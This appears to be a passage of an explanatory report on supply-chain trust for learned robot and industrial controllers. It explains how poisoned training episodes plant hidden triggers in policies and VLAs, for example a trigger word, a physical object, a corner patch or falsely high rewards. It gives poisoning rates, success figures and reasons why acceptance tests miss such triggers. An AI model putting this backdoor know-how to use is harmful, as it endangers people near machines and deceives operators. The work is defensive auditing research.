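# Training-data and supply-chain trust for learned controllers in safety-critical systems

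## What a control policy learns from, and what a hidden trigger is

A learned controller is software that steers a machine or an industrial process using behaviour it acquired through training, whereas a conventional controller follows rules that an engineer wrote. Companies now run learned controllers in gas plants, data-centre cooling systems, walking robots and cars. Training them takes a lot of material, such as recordings of earlier operation, simulators and models that somebody else has partly trained, and much of it can come from outside the organisation responsible for the machine. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) point out in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* that many users rely on externally trained models because smaller organisations often lack the resources to develop their own. Anyone who can alter the training material can change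 what the controller does, and can keep the change hidden until a chosen signal appears.

### Policy, reward and return

Take a robot arm that picks metal parts out of a bin and places them in a fixture. Several times a second its controller receives an *observation*: a camera image, the joint angles, the force on the gripper. It answers with an *action*, which here means a small movement of each joint and a command to open or close the gripper. The *policy* is the trained function that maps the observation to the action, usually a neural network. In formulas, π(a|s) stands for the probability that policy π takes action a when the observation is s. (Strictly, s is the state of the world and the observation is only a view of it. The difference does not matter here.)

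The arm's designer also needs a way to score it. A *reward* is a number assigned after each action, such as +1 when a part sits correctly in the fixture or −1 when one falls, with a small deduction for every second that passes. An *episode* is one recorded run, from a full bin to an empty one, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. Many training algorithms count later rewards slightly less than early ones in this sum.

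*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy built to control the air-cooling units of a server room. Every two to five minutes, the system collects an observation of about 80 numbers, including temperatures, humidity and the servers' power draw. For a room with 11 units, the action has 22 numbers, a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit. The reward starts from a constant and subtracts penalties for fan power, open valves, and air temperatures near or above a safety threshold. The training algorithm therefore treats the thermal limit as a penalty to weigh against energy use. Anyone able to rewrite the recorded rewards could shift that balance without changing any code.

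### Three ways to train

With *trial and error in a simulator*, the arm's policy starts with more or less random movements in a virtual cell, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm strengthens whatever led to a higher return. Engineers supply the scenarios and a reward, but don't have to specify how to grasp a part. Boston Dynamics ran over a million simulations for its four-legged robot Spot, with randomly varied stairs, terrain and ground friction, according to the company's *Starting on the right foot with reinforcement learning*. A policy trained this way fits the simulator's physics, including any mistakes and anything a third party has built in.

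*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy without a simulator, using a fixed set of recorded episodes with rewards, such as two years of logs from the arm's old controller. It looks for a policy that would have earned more reward than the recorded behavior did. Zhan and colleagues chose it because an accurate simulator of a server room is costly to build and because operators will not let a half-trained policy experiment on live servers. The algorithm cannot test an action during training, so if a record attaches a high reward to a bad action, only the other records can provide evidence against it.

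*Imitation learning* uses no reward. A human operator guides the arm through thousands of picks, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the operator's actions. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which commonly learn this way, take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bracket in the left fixture", and output robot actions. Developers usually start from a model already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations, so both sets of data affect how the VLA behaves. Imitation learning treats every demonstration as correct, so there is no reward score that could reveal a falsified one.

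### Learned controllers in service

The clearest industrial case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling the plant's acid gas removal, the step that strips corrosive gases from natural gas. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained and evaluated the agents in it, and then connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. The company reports that the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, but these are initial results from an evaluation that was still running.

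Zhan and colleagues trained their cooling policy with offline reinforcement learning. In experiments totalling 2,000 hours, it controlled the air-cooling units of a large commercial data centre and cut the cooling system's energy use by 14 to 21%. The developers report that it breached no safety limits.

Legged robots learn to walk in simulators. The Swiss firm ANYbotics explains in *Superior Robot Mobility* that its inspection robot, ANYmal, learns its gait entirely in simulation, and that the firm then tests the best model on the physical robot before updating the fleet. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum* reports that 200 are in use, with customers including the oil company BP and the steelmaker Outokumpu. Spot, another legged robot, combines a learned policy with an older controller that predicts the robot's motion from a physical model.

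In flight trials on 28 May and 3 June 2025, Centaur, an agent from the defence company Helsing (2025), controlled a Saab Gripen E fighter while a safety pilot stood ready to take over. Centaur learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy practises against versions of itself. Helsing says this training amounted to decades of virtual air combat.

Autonomous driving combines these training methods. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning during training, with a large simulator and a separate "Critic" that evaluates the driving. One component, which interprets complex scenes, builds on Google's general-purpose model Gemini and was trained further on Waymo's own driving data. A recorded dataset, a simulator and a pretrained model therefore all feed into one product. Waymo has driven 200 million autonomous miles,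 according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The clearest example of imitation is in Waymo's research. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents work on motion models that learn to copy expert drivers from large sets of demonstrations, but these slides do not establish how Waymo trained the cars now on the road.

All of these systems rely at least partly on reinforcement learning. The accounts of them come mostly from their developers, who say more about performance than about who checked the logs or the simulator.

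### The two aims of a backdoor

A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the *trigger*, is present. Suppose someone tampers with the arm's training so that the gripper opens whenever a small yellow sticker is visible on the rim of the bin. Without the sticker, the arm works as well as any other arm. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, treats a backdoored policy as two policies in one, one that fails when the trigger is present and one that performs competently otherwise.

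Two quantities make this exact. Let π be the clean policy that the same algorithm would have produced from unaltered material, and π⁺ the backdoored one. Write δ(s) for the observation s with the trigger added, and a⁺ for the planted action. The attacker's first aim is to make

$$\text{average over } s \text{ of } \; \pi^{+}(a^{+} \mid \delta(s))$$

as large as possible. In words: add the sticker to any scene the arm might face, and the gripper opens. This average is one way to express the *attack success rate*, the frequency with which the trigger produces the planted behaviour. The second aim is to make

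$$\text{average over } s \text{ of } \; \left| V_{\pi^{+}}(s) - V_{\pi}(s) \right|$$

as small as possible, where V(s) is the return that a policy can expect from s onwards when no trigger appears. In words: on an ordinary day the backdoored arm earns what the clean arm would have earned. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) state both aims in this way in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*. Where actions are continuous, as joint speeds are, they replace the probability in the first aim with the distance between the action taken and the planted one.

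The planted behaviour can be a whole policy rather than a single action. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a study of poisoned datasets, defines it as a policy aimed at the lowest possible return. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) separates instant triggers, such as a patch in one image, from sequential triggers, which unfold over several time steps. Vyas and colleagues add triggers made of ordinary things in an unusual arrangement, such as traffic lights and road markings that together mimic a rule that does not exist. For the arm, such a trigger could be three identical parts lying in a row.

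The aims conflict. Gong and colleagues found that altering a larger share of the records also damaged normal performance, so an attacker has reason to alter only a few. This reassures a buyer only a little, because the second formula compares the policy with a clean version that the buyer does not have. If an arm places 96% of its parts correctly, the buyer cannot tell from that figure that an untouched version would have placed 97%.

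### Poisoning, adversarial inputs and honest errors

*Poisoning* means deliberately altering training material to change what the trained policy does. It is a common way to plant a backdoor, but it can also cause harm without a trigger. For example, if a saboteur shifts every recorded gripper position by a centimetre, the trained arm will keep dropping parts, and the first serious test will expose the fault.

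In an *adversarial input* attack, the attacker takes a cleanly trained policy, searches for an image pattern that makes it fail, and prints the pattern on a sticker. On the factory floor, the attack may look just like the yellow sticker, and the part falls in both cases. But an audit of the training data would find nothing, because nobody tampered with the data and the weakness lies in how the network generalises.

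Training data can contain accidental errors. Somebody knocks the camera halfway through the recordings, or a faulty sensor logs the wrong force for a month. Such errors usually make the policy somewhat worse everywhere, but they can occasionally produce something close to a backdoor. If the night shift works under a yellow lamp and its operators habitually release parts early, a policy trained on their demonstrations may release early whenever the lamp is on. This is as dangerous to deploy as a deliberate backdoor, and inspecting the data could reveal either, but only an attacker chooses the signal to evade the tests.

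### Why acceptance tests miss it

An acceptance test runs the policy through many episodes and compares the return, or the number of failures, with a required level. A backdoor can show up only if the trigger turns up. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in a share q of test episodes, and that the episodes are independent of one another. One episode avoids it with probability 1 − q, and n episodes all avoid it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of meeting it at least once is

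$$1 - (1 - q)^{n}.$$

| Share of episodes that contain the trigger | Chance that 1,000 tests meet it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | about 300,000 |
| none | 0% | no number is enough |

As a rule of thumb, if a hidden trigger has probability q of appearing in each test, it takes about 3/q tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If q is 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 tests. If each test is one bin and the arm needs five minutes to empty it, the tests take 2,500 hours, or more than three months of continuous running on one machine. Large developers can divide those hours among many machines. Boston Dynamics runs its internal fleet of Spot robots for a total of over 2,000 hours a week, so it would reach 2,500 hours in about nine days.

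Testers may not notice a trigger even when it appears in their tests. A trigger with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 comes up about three times in 30,000 episodes. If a clean arm fails in 1% of episodes, the test log already holds about 300 failures, and three more will not stand out. When Boston Dynamics can reproduce a fall in simulation, it trains or tests against it. A fall that depended on a sticker missing from the simulator would probably not reproduce, and could easily be recorded as a one-off.

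All this assumes that the trigger can occur by chance. The attacker has good reason to choose one that can't, because an accidental activation would reveal the backdoor. Rathbun and colleagues include this in their definition, which requires that the normal task can never produce an observation containing the trigger. In that case q is zero, and more ordinary testing provides no further evidence about whether there is a backdoor, though it is still useful for finding ordinary faults. Vyas and colleagues, for example, trained one clean and one backdoored agent to cross a small grid world without stepping into lava. When they ran both through 1,000 episodes without the trigger, both scored about 95%.

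### One wrong action changes what follows

A controller's action helps determine its next observation, whereas a spam filter that mislabels one message doesn't change the next. If a robot arm opens its gripper too early, the part lands crosswise in the fixture. The next part then lands on top of it, the force readings jump, and the camera shows a scene that may be unlike anything in the training data. The harm from one planted action is the expected return after the right action minus the expected return after the wrong one, where the return includes every reward until the episode ends.

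Short triggers can therefore do disproportionate harm. In tests by Gong and colleagues, a trigger present for 5% of the time steps cut performance by 47 to 65%, depending on the task. Physical damage also cannot be undone, which is one reason Waymo (2026) checks every planned trajectory with a separate onboard system. This system is an example of a *safety filter*, an independent component that blocks or replaces actions outside set limits.

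The delay between cause and damage also makes the failure harder to investigate. The sticker may have left the camera's view well before the fixture jams. An engineer who reviews only the last seconds of the log would then see the policy failing in a situation it wasn't trained on, but not the trigger.

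## Who collects and checks the training data

To check whether a controller learned from tampered material, a reviewer needs a list of everything it learned from, including who made each input, who checked it and what they checked for. This is the controller's *provenance*, the documented origin of a dataset or model and every change made to it. The *curator*, whoever selects, checks and publishes a dataset, is often not the person who recorded it, so the list needs to include both.

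### Making the inventory

The training team works backwards from the finished policy and lists every dataset, simulator, pretrained model and piece of training software used to produce it, with the exact version and the address it came from. The team then does the same for whatever went into each of those, until it reaches either recordings made by a known person or an item whose creator nobody can name. The list includes models that only helped prepare the data, for example by writing captions, because their errors can also end up in the policy.

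Different checks find different errors in training data. A program that loads every file will find a missing video. Someone who watches the videos will see the arm drop a part, but won't notice that the recorded joint angles disagree with the picture. To find that mismatch, the team has to replay the episode by sending the recorded actions to a robot or simulator and comparing the result with the recording. The entry should therefore give the kind of check and the share of episodes it covered. It should also name everyone who can still change the files.

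### Recordings from known suppliers

Demonstrations recorded in-house are the easiest to trace. The team knows who guided the robot arm and on which day, and can ask that person about a strange episode or record it again. Someone other than the operator should still check the data, since an operator is unlikely to report his own tampering.

Recording is expensive, and in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026), Rathbun, Agha and colleagues connect this cost with the growth of open datasets and of companies that sell teleoperated demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot. They also consider a malicious supplier whose recordings look safe. A contract identifies a company the buyer can hold responsible, but not necessarily the people who steered the robot. Suppliers advertise quality. For example, *Community Dataset v1 (v3.0)*, a catalogue page from the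 data vendor Claru, offers custom datasets with "dense human annotations and quality assurance". That offer covers usable recordings and careful labels, but not vetting the operators or comparing the delivered files with the originals. A buyer can ask for both, along with an operator identifier for each episode, the names of subcontractors and a list of rejected episodes with the reasons.

Plant and vehicle-fleet logs come from machines in ordinary service. The company that runs the machines usually holds the logs, so an outside assessor depends on it for access. The inventory should list the people who calibrated the sensors, those who can edit the log database and, for offline reinforcement learning, whoever wrote the reward formula. In the server-room controller, for example, an engineer could change the reward's penalties after the data was recorded, without altering any sensor readings.

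### Academic pools and benchmark sets

University and industrial laboratories have published large sets of robot recordings. *Pure Vision Language Action (VLA) Models* (2025), a survey, lists 800,000 episodes for MT-Opt, 162,000 for RoboNet and 60,100 for BridgeData. Open X-Embodiment pools datasets from many laboratories, and DROID combines robot-arm demonstrations from several institutions. An inventory entry that says only "Open X-Embodiment" therefore covers recordings from many teams. The reviewer needs to know which datasets it includes, which laboratory recorded each one, and who at that laboratory looked at the episodes.

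*SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova et al., 2025) contrasts academic datasets, which follow standardised protocols, with the more varied recordings that hobbyists and small groups publish. A protocol makes an unusual episode easier to notice, but it does not show who could edit the files afterwards.

Many users also download these datasets from third parties rather than the original laboratory. The group behind Hugging Face's *LeRobot Raw* page hosts 102 datasets, including copies of DROID and RoboNet. A team that downloads DROID there relies on both the laboratories that recorded it and the people who made and maintain the copy.

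Benchmark sets for offline reinforcement learning, such as D4RL and its successor Minari, let researchers compare algorithms on the same recorded episodes. Anyone who trains a real controller on such a set needs to know which policy or person produced each episode and who assigned the rewards. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), a newer collection of 3,718 real-robot episodes, identifies the exact checkpoint, or saved model, that controlled the robot in each of its 3,118 runs by trained policies. The other 600 episodes are human demonstrations labeled "teleoperated", which gives the method but not the operator.

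The rewards in that collection depend on one judgement per episode. The last frame of a successful episode earns 1.0, and every other frame earns 0, including all frames of runs that the curators classed as suboptimal. Whoever decides what counts as a success therefore determines each episode's return, so the inventory should name them.

### Community uploads

Individual users contribute the public robot data with the least central control. LeRobot is an open-source library for robot learning from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets on its website, the Hub. Most of the library's contributors use cheap arms. According to *LeRobot* (2026), the paper on the library, more than half of the contributed datasets come from the SO-10X family of arms, which includes the SO-100 and SO-101.

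Publishing a dataset takes little effort. The official guide, Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0*, covers recording a dataset, pushing it to the Hub and loading it for training, but its steps don't include review by a second person. The public record for Trelis' *so100_test2* showed only four changes, all by one contributor, whose account name differed from the one in the dataset's address.

Hugging Face has gathered many of these uploads into larger sets. For the first, *Community Dataset v1*, the curators selected datasets by frame rate and minimum number of episodes, and also looked at video quality. They ask future contributors to follow the standard format, name cameras consistently, describe tasks precisely and carry out "quality validation checks". Hugging Face later released *community dataset v2* and the much larger *Lerobot Community Datasets v3*. A separate curator crawled the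 Hub, collected 1,242 community datasets and kept 981 after screening them with mechanical filters and an AI model, Opus 5 (Fontaine blog's *Survey*, 2026).

| Collection | Datasets | Contributors | Episodes | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA's training data, as published in 2025 | 481 | not given | 22,900 | 10.6 million |
| Community Dataset v1 | 128 | 55 | 11,132 | 5.1 million |
| Community Dataset v2 | 340 | 117 | 6,325 | 5.0 million |
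| Community Datasets v3 | 791 | 235 | 50,622 | 26.0 million |
| Fontaine blog's selection, August 2026 | 981 | not given | 52,507 | 24.8 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some recordings twice. The first two community sets contain SmolVLA's training data, while Hugging Face describes v3 as a new batch. Contributions are also uneven. Ten accounts supplied about a third of the datasets in v3 (270 of 791), and one of those accounts belongs to a hackathon rather than a person.

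Hugging Face began v3 with 851 datasets, removed 60, and repaired 16 that had failed to convert. It attributes 15 to 20 of the removals to missing video files and another 10 to 15 to incompatible data types, which leaves 25 to 35 without a published reason. A future buyer might learn as much from the missing reasons as from the datasets that were kept.

People with write access to a repository can change its contents after publication, even if its name includes a version number, so an inventory entry has to identify the exact revision. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *LeRobot* page listed 13 team members and 188 datasets, and v3 had been updated about three weeks earlier. Copies can also differ from the original. The converted copy of v1 in Claru's catalogue has 119 datasets from 52 contributors, nine datasets fewer than the original.

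LeRobot can also stream a dataset, fetching frames from the remote host during training without downloading the whole collection. Unless the team pins the dataset revision and keeps its own copy, the team may be unable to show later exactly which data the policy was trained on.

### Simulators and synthetic recordings

A simulator needs its own entry because its author decides what happens after every action. The reviewer should list the physics software, the models of the robot and its surroundings, the reward code, and who can change each one. Independent checks are hard to get. For example, Yokogawa trained and evaluated its gas-plant agents in the same Yokogawa simulator, so an error or a planted rule there could have affected both steps.

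Simulators also produce demonstrations for imitation learning. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) contains 250 successful episodes for each of 90 tasks. Trained policies generated the demonstrations for 34 tasks, and scripted motion planners generated those for the other 56. The trained policies are therefore part of the dataset's supply chain too. The developers kept only episodes that met the task's success condition, so the dataset's 100% success rate reflects this filtering and doesn't measure how reliable the policies and planners were. They also kept the simulator's random seeds, which determine each starting scene, so outsiders can recreate those scenes.

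The file format can also affect what data a team receives. One release of *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* includes a reward for every step, but the LeRobot release omits rewards. A team using the LeRobot version for offline reinforcement learning would have to get rewards from elsewhere and record their source in the inventory.

*World models* are neural networks that predict what a robot's cameras would see next. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues describe two ways to use them. In one, the user supplies a few real images and a written description of a task, and the world model generates a video of a robot carrying it out. A second model then estimates which actions would have produced that motion. No robot has performed the resulting "demonstration", which has at least four inputs: the real images, the written prompt, the world model and the model that estimated the actions. In the other, the world model replaces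 a simulator by predicting the next view for each action.

Few teams will train their own world model. Nvidia used 4,096 of its H100 processors to train Cosmos-Predict 2.5, and Rathbun, Agha and colleagues expect most developers of robot policies to use publicly known models. Many datasets that appear separate may therefore depend on the same supplier. World models can also carry poisoning from real recordings into synthetic ones, so the curator of a generated dataset has to account for both the input images and the generated videos.

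### Quality checks and malice

These curators document checks for poor quality, namely missing files, bad video, unsuitable frame rates and failed tasks. None of the published criteria for the community datasets covers contributors who alter data on purpose.

Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* that most work on curating robot data deals with failed runs, low-quality actions and redundant material. They instead study episodes in which the robot moves correctly but the written instruction is wrong, such as "open the oven" on a recording of a robot closing it. Such an episode can look plausible and pass standard quality filters. Their work concerns labelling errors, but a saboteur could also get deliberately false instructions past these filters.

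Quality checks catch crude sabotage. A success test, for example, will reject an upload in which the arm drops its part in every episode. But a careful attacker has good reason to submit clean video, working files and successful runs, because a backdoor is useful only if the policy otherwise works well. Passing a quality filter is therefore weak evidence of good intent.

Holk and colleagues also argue that checking labels by hand does not scale. That is true of the largest collections, but a company deploying a dangerous machine could still check many of its labels this way. Community Datasets v3 contains 251.5 hours of recordings. One person working 40 hours a week could watch all of it through one camera in a little over six weeks. Most of its datasets have two or three camera views, so watching every view separately would take roughly three to five months. The cost would be modest compared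 with that of many industrial projects, but a reviewer who watched every minute could still miss an altered number in the action record.

### Who controls the host

Because so much of this material sits on Hugging Face, the inventory also has to name the company that runs the site. On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*). Nvidia promised to keep the site open and neutral between hardware makers.

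Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by late October. Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The reported inquiries concern competition and do not cover how the site screens uploads.

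Nvidia is also, by its own account, the site's largest contributor, with more than 500 models and about half as many datasets (TechRadar, *'The planets aligned': Nvidia confirms $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*). If the purchase goes through, the same company could supply a team's world model, some of its robot data and the site from which the team downloads both. Nothing in this suggests misconduct, but a reviewer who treats the model developer and the host as two independent safeguards would be counting one company twice.

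### One arm policy, traced back

In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), Bühler and Schutera trained a robot arm to pick up a blue Lego brick and place it on a black square. They also tested whether a few poisoned episodes could plant a trigger. The clean version of their policy is a good example of an inventory because the data collected for it is simple. An operator who knew the equipment recorded 400 episodes of 15 seconds each. The researchers used 320 for training, 80 minutes in all, and kept the rest for testing. They started from *smolvla_base*, a public checkpoint of a small VLA that Hugging Face published with several partners.

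| Input | Who made it | Documented check | Last name in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 new episodes | One operator, using a second arm as the control | None described | An operator the team can question |
| *smolvla_base* | Hugging Face and its research partners | Performance tests in simulation and on real arms | The paper's authors |
| Vision-language model inside it | The developers of SmolVLM-2 | Needs its own inventory | The model's developers |
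| 481 community datasets | Individual users, laboratories and event teams | Robot type, episode count, data quality, frame coverage | Mostly account names |
| Rewritten task instructions | Another AI model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | Manual curation for the 128 datasets in v1 | The SmolVLA team, which wrote the prompt |

Bühler and Schutera first fine-tuned the public checkpoint for 100,000 steps, then used the result as the starting point for three separate policies. That intermediate model needs an entry too, because anyone who could replace it could affect all three policies.

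An inventory can easily get the public checkpoint wrong. In September 2025 the checkpoint's repository, Hugging Face's *smolvla_base*, showed 16 changes by six contributors, and its dataset field named only a pick-and-place set from LeRobot itself. A reviewer who copied that field into a form would have missed 481 other datasets. The files were also labeled "Safe", but Hugging Face's scan for malicious code cannot show how a trained policy will move an arm. Other accounts also host copies, including yrrhall in *SmolVLA (LeRobot)*, so the inventory entry needs both the account name and the model name.

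The checkpoint draws on both the community recordings and SmolVLM-2, a model that could already process images and text before it was trained on any robot data. SmolVLM-2 combines an image encoder called SigLIP with a language model called SmolLM2, and each has its own training data.

Shukor and colleagues list those recordings by account and dataset name, which is more than many developers disclose. Some accounts visibly belong to the paper's authors, so a named person can answer questions about those recordings. Others belong to a laboratory or a hackathon team, and many are nicknames. Several datasets come in pairs, with one name ending in "expert" and the other in "anomaly", and a few more end in "error", which suggests that some runs were deliberately abnormal. A reviewer should find out what those sets contain and how the team used them, since the policy may have learned to copy the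 abnormal behavior.

Many uploads had vague instructions such as "Hold", placeholder text or no instruction at all. The team gave the Qwen model sample frames and the original text, and asked for one short sentence beginning with a verb. In many cases, the policy therefore learned from words that the contributor never wrote. The team rewrote the instructions to tidy the labels. Rewriting might also remove a planted trigger word, but the team did not report testing it as a defence.

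Community Datasets v1 and v2 together hold 468 datasets and 17,457 episodes, which is 13 datasets and about 5,400 episodes short of the total in the SmolVLA paper. If the missing datasets accounted for the whole gap, they would average over 400 episodes each, compared with 87 in v1. More likely, the curators also counted differently or dropped episodes between versions. Hugging Face states that v1 is not the complete training set, but a reviewer would still need the SmolVLA team to reconcile the figures before treating the public files as the checkpoint's training data.

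The two sets come from at least 117 contributing accounts and at most 172, depending on how many appear in both. A reviewer cannot trace the pooled files directly to the people who contributed them. For one hackathon group in *community_dataset_v1*, a single Hugging Face staff account had committed everything. The folder keeps the group's name, but its change history begins with the curator's upload. To trace the data further back, the reviewer has to find the original repository, if it still exists, and write to whoever controls the account.

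Most of the community recordings can be traced only to an account name, with no known person behind it. The SmolVLA team can account for how it selected and processed the files, but it was not present when they were recorded. The 320 in-house recordings make up about 1.4% of the robot episodes used to train this policy.

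## How poisoned records plant a trigger through a fixed dataset

Anyone who can add or edit a few episodes in a training set can teach the policy an extra rule. The attacker needs no access to the training computer or the finished policy, because ordinary training turns the poisoned records into a backdoor. How many records this takes and what they must contain depend on the training method.

### Three bad episodes among 323

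Suppose the arm that sorts metal parts learns by imitation. A *poisoned record* then pairs an observation that contains the trigger with the wrong action, such as an image of the yellow sticker on the bin with a command to open the gripper. If the team has 320 good episodes, none with a sticker, and three poisoned ones, the poisoning rate is 3/323, or 0.93%.

Training adjusts the policy to reduce its average error over all N records:

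$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell\big(\pi(s), a\big) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell\big(\pi(\delta(s)), a^{+}\big)\right]$$

Here π(s) is the action the policy outputs, and ℓ measures how far it is from the recorded one. As before, δ(s) is an observation with the trigger added and a⁺ is the planted action. Training can reduce one sum with little effect on the other, because they cover different observations. It therefore moves towards a policy that opens the gripper only when it sees the sticker. That policy matches both the clean and the poisoned records, so its total error is lower than that of a policy that ignores the sticker and matches only the clean ones.

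The trigger's effect depends on the share of wrong actions among the records that contain it. If k poisoned records and m honest ones contain the trigger, a policy that recognises the sticker and has nothing else to go on will choose the planted action with a probability of about k/(k + m). Counted in episodes, that is 3/(3 + 0), or 100%. If 30 of the honest episodes had also shown a yellow sticker, it would be 3/33, or 9%. The 0.93% doesn't enter this calculation. A real network also draws on similar scenes without the sticker, so its probability of choosing the planted action may be below 100%.

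The poisoning rate affects how often training uses the poisoned records. Suppose the episodes are equally long and training makes 40,000 updates with 64 records each. It then draws 2.56 million records, many of them repeatedly, and about 24,000 of those draws are poisoned. The poisoned draws all train the same response to the sticker, and no other record contradicts them. The other 99% train the ordinary task as before, so ordinary performance barely changes.

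### A test on a real arm

Bühler and Schutera ran an experiment of this size with the Lego-moving smolVLA policy from the previous section. Their trigger was an invented word, "!Imperio", in the written instruction. They trained three policies on the same 320 clean episodes, plus zero, one and three poisoned episodes respectively. In a poisoned episode, the instruction begins with the trigger word, a single camera frame repeats for the full 15 seconds, and every action is the same arm position.

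Each policy then made 120 attempts on the real arm, 360 in all. The researchers used three wordings of the instruction, tested each one without the trigger word and with it at the front, in the middle and at the end, and ran every version ten times. An attempt succeeded if the arm placed the brick on the black square within 30 seconds.

| Poisoned episodes added | Poisoning rate | Success without the word (30 attempts) | Success with the word (90 attempts) |
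|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | 0.31% | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0.93% | about 50% | 0% |

Three poisoned episodes were enough to stop the arm from ever completing its task when the word was present. The word had this effect in all three positions, although the poisoned episodes contained it only at the front.

The researchers also compared each policy's predicted movements with 80 recorded episodes held out of training. Scores ranged from 0 for the worst match among all the results to 1 for the closest. Without the trigger word, all three policies scored about 0.94. With the word, the policy trained on one poisoned episode still scored 0.94, so it moved roughly correctly but too imprecisely to finish the task. The policy trained on three poisoned episodes scored 0.17 because it had learned to go to the fixed position. An engineer who saw a clumsy arm in one case and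 a locked arm in the other might not suspect that both failures had the same cause.

The trigger word reduced even the clean policy's success from about 50% to 27.8%, so only the further drop below 27.8% is the effect of the poisoning. Ordinary performance appeared unchanged, but 30 attempts per policy are too few to rule out a loss of ten percentage points. Bühler and Schutera tested one task, one robot, one model, one trigger word and one kind of harm. Their policy also failed about half of its ordinary attempts, which made it far less reliable than anything a factory would deploy.

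The poisoned episodes also entered training only in the last 40,000 steps, after 100,000 steps on clean recordings. The experiment therefore shows what a few poisoned episodes can do in a team's own recordings or in a batch it has bought. It doesn't test whether the effect of poisoned episodes in the community data used to train the public checkpoint would survive the team's later training on clean data.

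### Stopping a robot and steering it

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make a robot carry out a different task from start to finish, which is harder to teach than a locked arm. The trigger was a physical object, such as a cup, which the robot was meant to pick up and put on a plate whenever it was in view, whatever the instruction said. In one set of simulated tasks, they replaced 5 of 500 demonstrations (1%) with poisoned ones. The resulting VLA completed the planted task in 86.4% of 500 runs with the trigger and its ordinary task in 95.2% of 500 runs without it. The published figure for a clean version is 97.6%, although the test conditions may have differed.

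This result overstates what poisoned data can do alone, because the attackers in this study also controlled the fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues also ran two earlier attacks that mix clean and poisoned demonstrations in ordinary training. At the same 1% poisoning rate, averaged over four models and four sets of tasks, the robot completed the planted task in only 13% of triggered runs under one attack and 15.5% under the other. But it failed its proper task in about 80% of those runs, compared with 13% for clean policies that saw the trigger.

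A breakdown by stage explains the gap. With the two earlier attacks, the robot nearly always reached for the trigger object but often failed to release it or set it down properly. A handful of poisoned demonstrations was enough to spoil the original task, but the robot seldom completed another one. Even an incomplete attack can hurt someone nearby if the robot grabs the wrong object and drops it.

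The researchers repeated their attack on a real robot arm, with 2 poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. In 80 runs with the trigger, the arm completed the planted task 46 times and failed the instructed one 72 times. Without the trigger, the poisoned policy succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 62.5% for a clean policy.

### Poisoned records with correct actions

A poisoned record can also contain the right action. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) trained policies to drive a simulated racing car by imitation. They added a small red square to the corner of 5% of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerated, or 2.31% of all frames, and left the recorded actions unchanged. Researchers call this a *clean-label* attack.

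Every training frame with the square showed the car accelerating, so the policy learned to accelerate whenever the square appeared. In tests with the square, it accelerated in 96% of frames. A policy trained on clean data accelerated in 31%, since accelerating is often the right choice anyway. Without the square, the poisoned policy scored an average of 839 points and the clean one 841.

Kalra and colleagues then raised the share of marked frames. Ordinary driving held up until they had marked 70 to 80% of the acceleration frames, and collapsed when they had marked all of them. Based on the arithmetic above, this may be because the policy then has no examples of accelerating without the square.

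The harm also depended on timing. When the researchers showed the trigger at 100 random moments in a run, the average score fell from 833 to 795, but it fell below −4,700 when they chose the moments. Unwanted acceleration does little harm on a straight road but can throw the car off the track in a bend. A tester who knows the trigger but shows it at random could therefore mistake a dangerous backdoor for a minor one.

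### False rewards in offline reinforcement learning

Most offline reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate the *value* of each action, meaning the return to expect after taking it, and favour high-value actions rather than simply copying the recorded ones. Training on a record that shows the arm dropping a part and includes the true penalty therefore steers the policy away from that mistake. To poison these algorithms, a record must contain the trigger, the wrong action and a falsely high reward.

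Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the value of action a in scene s is

$$Q(s, a) = r + V(s'),$$

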